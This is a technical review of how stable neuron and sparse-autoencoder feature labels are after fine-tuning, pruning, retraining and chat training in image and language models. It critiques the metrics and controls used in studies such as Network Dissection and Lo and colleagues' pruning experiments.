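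A unit can also keep its label when it matches the concept less well. A dog unit whose IoU falls from 0.20 to 0.05 is still labeled a dog unit if no other concept scores higher.

In the other direction, a label can flip when the unit has barely changed. These made-up scores show how:

| Concept | IoU before | IoU after |
|---|---|---|
| White | **0.061** | 0.060 |
| Waterfall | 0.059 | **0.062** |

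The unit's label changed from "white" to "waterfall" because concept scores shifted by a few thousandths. Its top images could easily be the same as before. Bau, Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that one unit might detect several concepts, but they kept only the highest-ranking one. Recording the other high-ranking concepts and their scores would make it easy to spot when a label has changed because of such small differences.

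Counting unchanged labels also treats every change as equally large. A unit that goes from "dog" to "horse" counts the same as one that goes from "dog" to "waterfall", although the old label describes the first unit much better than the second.

### What the percentages support

The two percentages are far above chance, so the fine-tuned units did inherit a good deal from the original ones. If the labels were spread evenly over 50 concepts and fine-tuning shuffled them at random, only about 2% of units would keep the same label. A popular label would raise this figure, but not by much. If a fifth of the units were dog detectors both before and after fine-tuning, chance matches on "dog" would add 4 percentage points.

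The two percentages differ by less than 2 points. Each would have a standard error of about 3 points if the units were independent, so the difference is too small to show that labels survive better in one direction than in the other.

It is also unclear how many of the persistent labels were right to begin with. The units that kept their label and those that changed add up to 256, so the count seems to include units whose best match was poor. In an AlexNet trained on Places, human raters judged 194 of the 256 conv5 units interpretable. They accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels for those 194 units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. They accepted only 39% of its texture labels. Some labels that lasted through fine-tuning were therefore probably poor descriptions both before and after it.

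The fixed list of concepts can hide a change in a unit or exaggerate one. If the list has "dog" but no breeds, a unit that narrows from all dogs to terriers will keep its label. If the list has two near-synonyms, a trivial change in the unit may switch its label from one to the other. A unit may also respond to something missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room (Zhou and colleagues' example), in which case it will get a weak match or none.

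#### The missing control

The experiment has no control in which the ImageNet network continues training on ImageNet. Some units would probably have changed label even then, and without knowing how many, it is impossible to tell how much of the 46% that changed was due to the switch to scenes.

Zhou and colleagues followed some units during ordinary training on Places. One was already detecting snowy mountains after 2,446 training steps. Two others detected roads before switching to cars and airplanes. So a unit's label can change even when the task stays the same, but the researchers do not report how many of the 256 units changed labels, or how many were still changing late in training.

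Later work suggests that neurons' concepts may change little late in training. Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, labelled the neurons of ResNet-18 at intervals while it learned Places, and placed each neuron on a map of meanings according to how well different concepts fitted it. The neurons started close together, near the textures, and then spread out. After the early part of training, most stayed near their concepts, and two of the neurons followed closely kept theirs for the last 30 of 40 epochs. If AlexNet's units settle in the same way, most of the changes in the transfer experiment came from the new task. But this evidence comes from a map and a few examples in another network, not from a count of labels. A proper control would be to keep training AlexNet on its original task, with the same settings and number of steps as the fine-tuning, and count the labels that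 changed.

#### How firmly a label is attached

Even without further training, a neuron's label may depend on which images are in the probing dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by randomly drawing images from the probing dataset, with replacement, to make new sets of the original size. Each new set leaves out about 37% of the images and repeats some of the others. They relabelled the same neurons on each set and recorded how often each neuron's most frequent label came up. They tested Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels with the image-and-caption model CLIP and needs no annotated regions.

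| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The figures in the table are averages over neurons. They are higher than the rate at which two separate resamples would agree, because both have to produce the same label. For Network Dissection on ResNet-50, two resamples would agree on between 63% (0.792 squared) and 79% of labels. For ConvNeXt-Base, they would agree on between 8% and 28%, so most labels would differ even though the network is identical.

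Subtracting these figures from Zhou and colleagues' result would be a mistake, because that study used the same Broden images throughout and an unchanged AlexNet would have kept every label. Resampling measures how close a neuron's top-scoring labels are to each other. If leaving out a third of the images changes a neuron's label, a slight change in the neuron may change it too. The three networks in the table differ so widely that the ResNet-50 figure doesn't show how close the labels' scores were in AlexNet.

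As a remedy, Yan and colleagues also propose giving each neuron a set of labels instead of one. They add labels in order of frequency until the set covers a chosen share of the resamples. With Network Dissection, covering 90% took about two labels per neuron in ResNet-50 and seven in ConvNeXt-Base. A consistency check could count a new label as a change only if it fell outside the neuron's original set. Under this rule, Unit 15's move to "waterfall" might count as a change but its move to "white" might not.

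### Newer ways of labelling image neurons

Image-labelling methods have changed a great deal since this experiment, but no one appears to have repeated its unit-by-unit count with the methods of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent study is *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025), which used CLIP-Dissect to label three vision transformers, a newer type of image network, before and after fine-tuning. The two fine-tuning tasks were telling apart 200 species of bird and classifying eight types of blood cell under a microscope.

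CLIP-Dissect scores every probing image against every word in a list and gives each neuron the word that best fits the images that activate it. The list here was 20,000 common English words. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 40% of the neurons. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers. After training on blood cells, more neurons had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, activities, animals and plants. The bird task changed the networks less, and one of them, DINOv2, hardly changed.

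These are totals for whole layers, so they cannot be compared with Zhou and colleagues' 54%. If ten neurons changed from "dog" to "bird" and ten others changed from "bird" to "dog", the totals would stay the same even though 20 labels had become wrong.

Another problem with the blood-cell result is that the probing images came from ImageNet and Broden, which are mostly everyday pictures. A neuron that had learned to detect one type of cell would have had few or no such cells to activate on, and might have got a label like "purple" from the images that most resembled them. The shift towards colours and textures may be real, since colour and shape help distinguish blood cells, but the choice of probing images could produce a similar shift.

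#### Labels with several parts

A label can also be a logical formula, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) builds formulas of up to three concepts. It replaces Broden's human annotations with a segmentation model that can mark regions for any concept the user types in. It also labels five ranges of activation separately, while Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations. In the highest range, its formulas had an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human annotations, although each score was measured against its own set of regions.

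Formulas would make partial changes visible. If unit 15's formula had changed from "dog AND white" to "waterfall AND white", readers could see that "white" had stayed the same. The activation ranges could reveal changes among weaker activations, which a list of top images misses.

The drawback is that there are far more labels to choose from. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and the three connectives that La Rosa and Gilpin allow (AND, OR and AND NOT), about 15 billion three-concept formulas can be written, though many are equivalent. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of choosing the wrong label. This limit rises in proportion to the number of candidates and falls steeply as the dataset grows or the best label's lead increases, but among billions of formulas that lead will often be tiny. Comparing the parts of two formulas should therefore be more reliable than checking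 whether the formulas are identical.

The list of concepts must also stay the same for both measurements. The segmentation model assigns each pixel the most likely concept on the list, so adding "waterfall" could reassign some "river" pixels and alter the labels of neurons that have not changed.

#### Labels that a language model keeps revising

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons without a fixed list of concepts. A language model suggests a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model is given the scores so far and suggests another concept, ten times in all, before proposing a more general summary. One neuron was first labelled "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly, which led to the summary "physical exercise". On average, about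 a quarter of the concepts *LINE* found were missing from predefined lists.

In a benchmark that also uses generated pictures, LINE's labels did better than CLIP-Dissect's. ResNet-50 neurons activated more strongly on a picture of their label than on a control picture 97% of the time with LINE's labels and 87% with CLIP-Dissect's. The benchmark may favour LINE because it resembles the way LINE searches for labels. A second measure is the correlation between a neuron's activations and how well each image fits its label. On this measure, the earlier method by Bai and colleagues did better on both networks trained on Places.

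Better labels could give a consistency check a more trustworthy starting point, but free wording makes the check harder. If the comparison required identical words, "weightlifting" and "physical exercise" would count as a change, so the check would need to measure similarity in meaning. LINE also involves chance, both in the language model's suggestions and in the generated pictures, so two runs on the same unchanged neuron may end with different labels. Anyone using it before and after fine-tuning would first have to run it several times on the original network to see how often that happens.

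## Language models pruned and retrained

About half of AlexNet's units kept their labels when the network was fine-tuned on a new task. Lo and colleagues changed their language models more drastically, by pruning the half of the neurons most closely associated with place names and then retraining the models. They wanted to know which neurons would come to represent the lost concept, and what those neurons had responded to before.

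### Which neurons they removed

The experiment used DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. Lo and colleagues give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but their results cover only 12 layers plus the embeddings, which matches the smallest version, with about 124 million. Each model first learned named entity recognition, the task of marking words that name a person, place, organisation or other entity. The English training sentences contain 7,140 labelled places.

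To find the neurons tied to place names, the researchers used a second set of sentences in which words have concept labels. For each neuron they calculated

difference = |average activation on place names − average activation on other words|

and sorted the neurons from the largest difference to the smallest. They pruned the top half, retrained the model on named entity recognition, and inspected it every two epochs until the eighth.

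A neuron's concept saliency is a score based on its position in this ranking. The first 100 neurons get 1.0, the next 100 get a slightly lower score, and so on.

The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so a neuron can have high saliency even if it activates less on place names than on other words. A neuron that averages 0.2 on place names and 1.4 on other words ranks as high as one with those averages reversed. This may be why one neuron with a saliency of 1.0 has the top tokens "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe", while another with a lower saliency of 0.81 has "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian" among its top five.

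A signed score avoids the problem. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) subtract a neuron's average activation on unrelated text from its average on the task of interest, then divide by its standard deviation. A neuron whose average is lower on the task gets a negative score.

### How quickly performance came back

F1 combines precision (how many of the names the model marks are correct) with recall (how many of the real names it finds). It runs from 0 to 1. These are averages over three runs, for all types of name:

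| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After pruning, DistilBERT nearly stopped working, but it recovered almost completely within two epochs of retraining. DistilGPT2 lost only about a ninth of its score and ended up better than it began, probably because its original three epochs of fine-tuning were too few.

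The random-pruning control makes these results harder to interpret. If the removed neurons were the ones DistilGPT2 relied on most, removing them should have hurt performance more than removing the same number at random, but random pruning did far more damage. Lo and colleagues consider this unsurprising and cite the slower recovery after random pruning as evidence that fast recovery is specific to concept neurons. But the randomly pruned model started from a lower score and gained more in the first two epochs, 0.111 compared with 0.069 for the model whose concept neurons were removed.

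The researchers ran the control only on DistilGPT2, so it is unclear whether DistilBERT would have collapsed after losing any half of its neurons. The damage extended beyond place names. In one run, F1 fell from 0.959 to 0.049 on place names and from 0.936 to 0.028 on all names. Removing the neurons most closely tied to person names instead reduced F1 on all names to 0.037.

Siam and colleagues found a more selective effect when they removed about 10% of the neurons in models specialised for mathematics or programming. When they removed the neurons most relevant to the specialism, the models lost their specialised ability entirely but still did fairly well on general questions and dialogue. Removing the least relevant 10% from the larger mathematics model reduced its accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%.

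DistilBERT's fast recovery doesn't show that traces of the concept survived the pruning, either. The retraining sentences had places marked in them, so the model was taught the concept again. Testing for traces would require comparing its speed with that of a model that had never learned the concept. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison for a network that had learned an artificial grammar and was then fine-tuned to stop using some of its rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from random weights, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

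### Where the place names reappeared

Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer, layer 6, contained 22.1% of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5, more than any other layer. After retraining, it contained 9.0%, and layer 4 contained the most, at 20.1%. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

The results for the other two models support this conclusion less strongly. In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly across layers, but the last layer's share grew the most, from 0.8% to 11.2%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 25.8% to 7.8% after the removal of place neurons and rose from 7.0% to 28.3% after random pruning. The two starting figures should be similar, since both describe DistilGPT2 fine-tuned on the same task before any pruning. One of the tables may have two columns swapped, which would reverse the direction of the change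 it reports.

Saliency is also a relative measure. The top 100 neurons score 1.0 even in a model that can barely recognise places, and the average over all neurons is always about 0.5. After the person-name experiment, the averages for layers 3 to 6 of DistilBERT were between 0.76 and 0.87, probably because many pruned neurons stayed inactive and ranked at the bottom. If the whole pruned half ranked there, every other neuron would score above 0.5 whatever it had learned, so a rise in a layer's average saliency comes partly from the ranking itself.

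The top tokens are better evidence that the concept returned. Lo and colleagues list them for five of the most salient DistilBERT neurons after two epochs. One neuron's top five changed from "Wilcox", "Clintons", "Navarro", "Peterson" and "Wallis" to "Straits", "Town", "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another's changed from "M20", "Laws", "Nafta", "Flight" and "WTO" to a list that includes "Ghana", "Normandy" and "Troy". None of the five neurons kept any of its top tokens, so a consistency check based on shared tokens would have given each a Jaccard overlap of 0.

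### Why different tokens can count as similar

The second score, concept similarity, compares a neuron's top five tokens before pruning with its top five after retraining. It is the cosine between the average embeddings of the two sets. The embeddings come from Word2Vec, an older method that gives words similar vectors if they appear in similar contexts. Lo and colleagues treat a value above 0.5 as evidence of a meaningful relationship.

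Averaging can turn a weak resemblance between individual words into a high score for the lists. Suppose that every word vector has length 1, that the cosine between any two different words is *c*, and that the lists share *s* of their five tokens. There are 25 ways to pair a token from one list with a token from the other. Of these pairs, *s* are identical and the rest have cosine *c*. When a list is paired with itself, five pairs are identical and 20 are not. The score is therefore

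similarity = (*s* + (25 − *s*)*c*) / (5 + 20*c*).

| Shared tokens | Jaccard overlap | Similarity if *c* = 0 | Similarity if *c* = 0.1 | Similarity if *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Even with no tokens in common, the score is above 0.5 whenever *c* is above 1/6. This high score is useful when the old label still fits the new tokens. But names from news stories may be this similar simply because they occur in similar sentences. A neuron that switched from surnames to places could then score above 0.5, although "surnames" no longer described any of its top tokens.

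The score is also a poor guide when a neuron's label becomes only partly correct. Suppose a neuron labelled "animals" keeps two animal words and gains three place names, with *c* = 0.1. Its similarity is 0.61, above the threshold, but the old label fits only two of the five tokens, so anyone relying on it would miss the places. Counting how many of the five tokens fit the old label would reveal this, and the count could be reported alongside the similarity.

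The 0.5 threshold also lacks a chance baseline from pairs of different neurons. Lo and colleagues calculated similarity for the randomly pruned DistilGPT2, but that still compares each neuron with an earlier version of itself. If most pairs of different neurons also scored above 0.5, passing the threshold would mean very little.

### Old and new concepts in one neuron

Lo and colleagues argue that retrained neurons are often polysemantic, responding to both the removed concept and their original one. Their main example is neuron 4148, which after retraining responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" as well as new place-related words. "Egyptian" is weak evidence of polysemanticity because it fits the new concept as well as the neuron's original words.

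A second example is neuron 2405 in the person-name experiment, which began with the tokens "exist", "investment", "halt", "substitution" and "dog". After eight epochs it had "exist", "Las", "Hoover", "Spencer" and "es". Only "exist" remained, and some of the new tokens are names. The original five have no obvious theme, so it is hard to say which old concept the neuron kept.

Both neurons had mixed lists before pruning, so these examples cannot show that retraining made them polysemantic. Five tokens are too few to measure how mixed a list is, because replacing one changes a fifth of it. With the top 100 tokens, researchers could count how many named places before pruning and after retraining, and check whether the rest still matched the neuron's earlier responses.

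In the first version of their paper, Lo and colleagues wrote that their results demonstrate that models can blend old and new concepts in single neurons. In the version published in August 2024, they changed "demonstrates" to "suggests".

### Were some neurons primed?

Lo and colleagues also suggest that the neurons that came to respond to place names were "primed" for them because they had responded to something similar before. In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency after retraining tended to have high similarity scores. In DistilGPT2, however, most neurons scored above 0.5 for similarity regardless of their saliency, so having responded to a similar concept before did not distinguish the neurons that came to respond to place names from the others.

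The averages by layer from the person-name experiment are even less favourable to priming. After eight epochs, DistilBERT had these values:

| Layer | Average saliency for person names | Average similarity to original tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 0.797 | 0.209 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.107 |
| 6 | 0.872 | 0.043 |

The layer most strongly tied to person names had changed the most. However, Lo and colleagues also found a dense cluster of individual neurons that scored above 0.5 on both saliency and similarity, so the pattern among neurons within a layer may differ from the pattern across layers. Still, the layer averages show that many neurons in the most salient layers had little in common with what they were before pruning and retraining.

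Lo and colleagues say the exact relationship between saliency and similarity is unclear. They report standard deviations of 0.205 for saliency and 0.199 for similarity. A standard deviation of 0.2 is large next to a similarity threshold of 0.5. If similarity were normally distributed with that standard deviation and a mean of 0.6, about three in ten neurons would be below the threshold.

Later evidence from a simpler setting also gives little support to priming. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that relearned an erased logical clause while being fine-tuned on unrelated clauses. The size of the weight changes during recovery did not differ significantly between neurons with different roles. Recovery involved all of them, rather than a few already suited to the lost clause.

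### Evidence from larger models

Larger models can also regain what researchers have removed, but no study appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison of token lists on them. Most recent work is on unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers instead of zeroing its neurons. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), the score of the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B fell from 78.9 to 0 after unlearning and returned to 78.2 after retraining. Prompts designed to draw out the forgotten material did not bring it back, so recovery required changing the weights.

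Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, to forget facts about celebrities. They estimated each neuron's contribution to the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer's probability is to that activation. Most unlearning methods created or strengthened negative contributions from some neurons but did little to reduce the positive contributions from others.

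When Yang and colleagues retrained Llama on a tenth of the forgotten facts, it also recovered many of the others. For one common unlearning method, retraining raised accuracy on those other facts from 0% to 68%, compared with 92% for the original model. Smaller rises are hard to interpret because each question had three options and the test left out questions that the unlearned model had answered correctly, so a model that began guessing again would score about 33%. Llama's accuracy after retraining exceeded that level for four of the six standard unlearning methods tested.

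This recovery differs from the one Lo and colleagues describe. A neuron that supports a fact throughout has not taken up a new concept, and its top-activating inputs might stay the same while the model loses the answer and then regains it. Yang and colleagues measured neurons' contributions to answers, not their top-activating inputs, so their results do not establish how many labels would still be accurate.

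Whether a removed concept returns may also depend on parts of the model that the removal left unchanged. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased concepts such as Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about each concept. Llama's accuracy on four-option questions about the erased concept returned to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, which edit the layers where researchers usually look for concept neurons. It reached only 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, with a method that also edited the embeddings of words related to the concept. Unedited embeddings may continue to supply later neurons with information about the concept, so those neurons can respond to it again after little training.

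The retraining text also affects how much a model recovers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten answers after fine-tuning on sentences with the same form about other people or things, but not after fine-tuning on text about the forgotten subject in a different format. Lo and colleagues retrained their models on the original task, with places still labelled, so both the form and the concept favoured recovery. Fine-tuning on less closely related text might have restored less.

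The most direct follow-up to their experiment is *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025), which studied attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the smallest GPT-2. In a sentence such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", certain heads copy the name "Rebecca" to the end. The researchers fine-tuned the model on sentences with the wrong final name until those heads stopped doing this, then retrained it on correct ones. The same heads regained their function within a few epochs. Fine-tuning had changed their weights without setting them to zero, which may be why the function returned to the same heads.

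## Base and chat versions of the same language model

Developers often release a language model in two versions. The base model has learned to continue text from the web and elsewhere. The chat model is the same network after further training on instructions and conversations, which teaches it to answer questions and refuse some requests. Unlike the pruning in Lo and colleagues' models, chat training doesn't zero any neurons, so more of the old explanations might still hold afterward. If they do, researchers could explain the base model's neurons once and reuse those explanations for every chat model built on it.

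### Autoencoders that still fit

Most of the evidence concerns features of sparse autoencoders. In 2024, researchers trained one autoencoder on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations with the base autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the chat model predicted the next token. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model predicted about as well as it did with its own autoencoder.

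However, the swap failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. It also failed for activations of extreme size, which occurred on less than 1% of tokens, mostly the start-of-text marker and line breaks. For Mistral-7B, training the base autoencoder on a further 5 million tokens of chat activations fixed this, whereas training an autoencoder from scratch took 800 million.

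If an autoencoder trained on the base model reconstructs the chat model's activations well, its feature directions are still enough to describe those activations, but the feature labels may no longer hold. Suppose the base model has a feature labelled "apologies", and the chat model also uses that direction whenever someone asks for medical advice. The autoencoder would reconstruct the activations as well as before, but "apologies" would no longer describe the feature.

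A small course project came closer to a consistency check by sampling about 1,000 features from a base autoencoder and correlating each feature's activations in the base model with its activations in a fine-tuned version on the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 for a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics but only 0.39 for a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code. About a tenth of the features in the Gemma comparison still scored above 0.8. The project did not test ordinary chat models, and a feature's top inputs can change even when its correlation is high.

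### Which features are active on the same token

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the transfer test on six pairs of base and chat models. The pairs cover two sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the base models at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the network's depth. Each autoencoder has 65,536 features and uses a rule called TopK, which keeps the 100 highest-scoring features for each token and sets the rest to zero.

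The researchers measured the share of variation in the activations that each autoencoder failed to reproduce. Switching the text from web pages to conversations, still on the base model, raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%, so most of the 7–8% total came from the change in text rather than chat training. On the chat models, the base autoencoders did about 9% worse than autoencoders trained on those models. This gap might have been larger with equal training, since the chat autoencoders had only a quarter as much as the base ones. The Qwen models showed very little loss, which the researchers attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

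Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training keeps the base model's features but changes when they activate, an account they call feature drift. They consider it incomplete to explain successful transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations, as earlier researchers had.

The researchers ran the same web text through the base and chat models and kept the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across models). For each of these tokens, they calculated the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the base model and those active in the chat model, which they call the intersection ratio. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and depths. If 100 features were active in each model, the two would share between about 18 and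 67 of them.

#### Features per input, or inputs per feature

The intersection ratio compares the features active in each model on one input. A consistency check would instead compare the inputs that most activate one feature. In this made-up example, each model has two active features per input. "Both" marks a feature that is active in both models, and "base" or "chat" marks one that is active only in that model.

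| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Overlap for the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | both | base | chat | | 1/3 |
| Match report | both | chat | base | | 1/3 |
| Contract | both | base | chat | | 1/3 |
| Poem | | chat | base | both | 1/3 |
| **Overlap for the feature** | **3/3** | **0/4** | **0/4** | **1/1** | |

The intersection ratio, which uses the rows, is 1/3 for every input. The columns show that features 1 and 4 are active on the same inputs as before, while features 2 and 3 have swapped all of theirs. A network in which every feature had kept some of its inputs and lost others could also have a ratio of 1/3.

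The ratio can also be high when a label is wrong. If a rare feature starts activating on entirely different inputs and nothing else changes, it changes at most one of the 100 places on any token. The overlap on the affected tokens is still 99/101, or about 0.98.

Galichin and colleagues collected the activations needed to compare the columns. They ran 10 million tokens through each pair of models, and an average feature would be active on about 15,000 of them, enough to rank its top inputs in each model. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a base model and its chat version. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar measure for different families of models, such as Llama and Falcon, whose activations a single autoencoder maps into a shared space. The median Jaccard overlap per feature was 0.569, but this covers only 590 candidate features of 32,768.

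#### How much the low ratio shows

The overlap ratio of 0.1 to 0.5 covers only tokens the researchers selected because the two models diverged on them. It does not directly measure overlap on the other 83–87%. If the average overlap were 0.3 on 13% of tokens and 0.8 on the rest, the average over all tokens would be 0.74.

A low ratio could also mean that the base autoencoder describes the chat model badly and activates features more or less arbitrarily. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues point to the small loss in reconstruction and to a second measure, the explained ratio:

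explained ratio = error of the reconstruction / distance between the two models' activations

The explained ratio is the autoencoder's mean squared error in reconstructing the chat model's activations, divided by the mean squared distance between the base and chat activations. It was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstructions were closer to the chat activations, on average, than the base activations were. This shows that the autoencoder captures some of what is distinctive about the chat model on these tokens. But the choice of tokens made a low ratio easier to achieve, because the same reconstruction error gives a lower ratio when the two models' activations differ more. For two activations of equal length, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine) times the squared length, which is 0.2 times the squared length at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.02 times at 0.99. An autoencoder with an error of 0.1 times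 the squared length would have a ratio of 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

The TopK rule may account for part of the low overlap. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested TopK autoencoders on small Pythia language models and found that setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Many inactive features score just below the cutoff, so a small change in the autoencoder's input can lift one above it and push another out. The cutoff was only 6–15% of the highest score on the same token, so the features that swap places tend to be weak.

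Jaccard overlap gives the weakest active feature the same weight as the strongest. The overlap falls to 0.5 when 33 of the 100 features are replaced, which a single small disturbance is unlikely to cause. But the activations on these tokens had changed a good deal, and some of the replacements may be weak features that barely crossed the cutoff. It would help to measure the overlap among the 10 or 20 strongest features, and the overlap after adding random noise to the base activations until their cosine similarity with the originals matches the chat model's. If noise alone gave an overlap of 0.3, a similar overlap after chat training would be poor evidence that training had reassigned the model's features.

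The same researchers also looked at harmful requests in Gemma-2-2B. The base and chat versions shared only 5 of the 64 features most strongly tied to such requests, although the two versions received the requests in different formats.

### Similar activations, different features

It is tempting to assume that the overlap was high on the tokens that Galichin and colleagues left out, because the two models' activations had a cosine of at least 0.9 there. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, gives a reason for doubt. He started with the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks, so his results concern what further training does to a model that has already had chat training. One task was MultiNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. After 2,000 examples, he compared the activations with those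 before fine-tuning, both directly and through an autoencoder trained on the original model:

| Layer (of 26) | Cosine between activations | Cosine between feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The pattern was similar for mathematics problems and for refusing harmful requests, where the features' cosine at layer 22 fell to about 0.71. Most of the change on MultiNLI came in the first 400 examples, when the cosine fell from 1 to 0.740.

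Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length. The autoencoder sets a feature's activation to zero when it falls below that feature's threshold, so a moderate shift in the model's activations can switch features on or off. Unlike Jaccard overlap, the cosine between feature activations gives the most weight to strongly active features, so a value of 0.557 suggests that more than the weakest features had changed. However, Chopra measured the change on new examples of the task he had just trained the model on, where it was probably largest.

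Chopra also looked up the existing labels of the features that fine-tuning disturbed most. At layer 22, 40% of those disturbed by fine-tuning on MultiNLI had labels related to computer code, although the task contains none. He concludes that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features. However, the percentage comes from only ten features, and the conclusion depends on the labels being accurate. If a "code" feature switches on or off while the model reads ordinary English sentences, the label may never have covered everything the feature responds to.

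### Labels read from the weights

Individual neurons are easier to follow through chat training because each keeps its position in the network. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) labelled the 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama 3.1 8B without running any text through the model. He passed each neuron's incoming weights directly through the model's last layer, which normally turns the final activation into a probability for each next token, and used the token with the highest probability as the neuron's label.

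The top token was the same in the base model and the chat version in 75.4% of cases. One neuron in layer 26 had the label "dog" in both. When Davies set the neuron's activation to a high value, the chat model always gave dogs as its favourite animal when asked.

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, agreement this high can't be chance. Requiring an exact match may understate it, since the dog neuron also scored highly on "puppy", and a switch between two such words would count as a change. But these labels are output tokens, not descriptions of the inputs that activate a neuron. If chat training changes the earlier layers, a neuron with the same weights can start to activate on different text. The result therefore shows that most neurons' weights changed too little to affect their top token, but not that three quarters of labels based on top-activating inputs would still hold.

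The labels also don't reliably describe a neuron's effect. Davies found a neuron labelled "California", but the base model became more likely to say "California" when the neuron's activation was strongly negative.

### Why separately trained autoencoders don't match

Researchers who train a new autoencoder on the chat model, instead of reusing the base model's, can't match features by number. They have to pair them by a measure of similarity, such as the cosine between their directions. Many features still have no match, which also happens when both autoencoders are trained on the same language model.

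In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some feature in the other autoencoder was at least 0.7.

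Among autoencoders trained on the same unchanged GPT-2, a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. So if a quarter of the features in a base model's autoencoder have no match in the chat version's autoencoder, the difference could come from training two autoencoders, since two trained on the same GPT-2 would differ by roughly that much. To attribute missing features to chat training, a researcher would need to train at least two autoencoders on the base model and measure how much their features differ.

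With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises large feature activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them, had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features are not simply noise. Although the individual directions differ, the unstable features of one autoencoder together span much the same region of activation space as those of another. They reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

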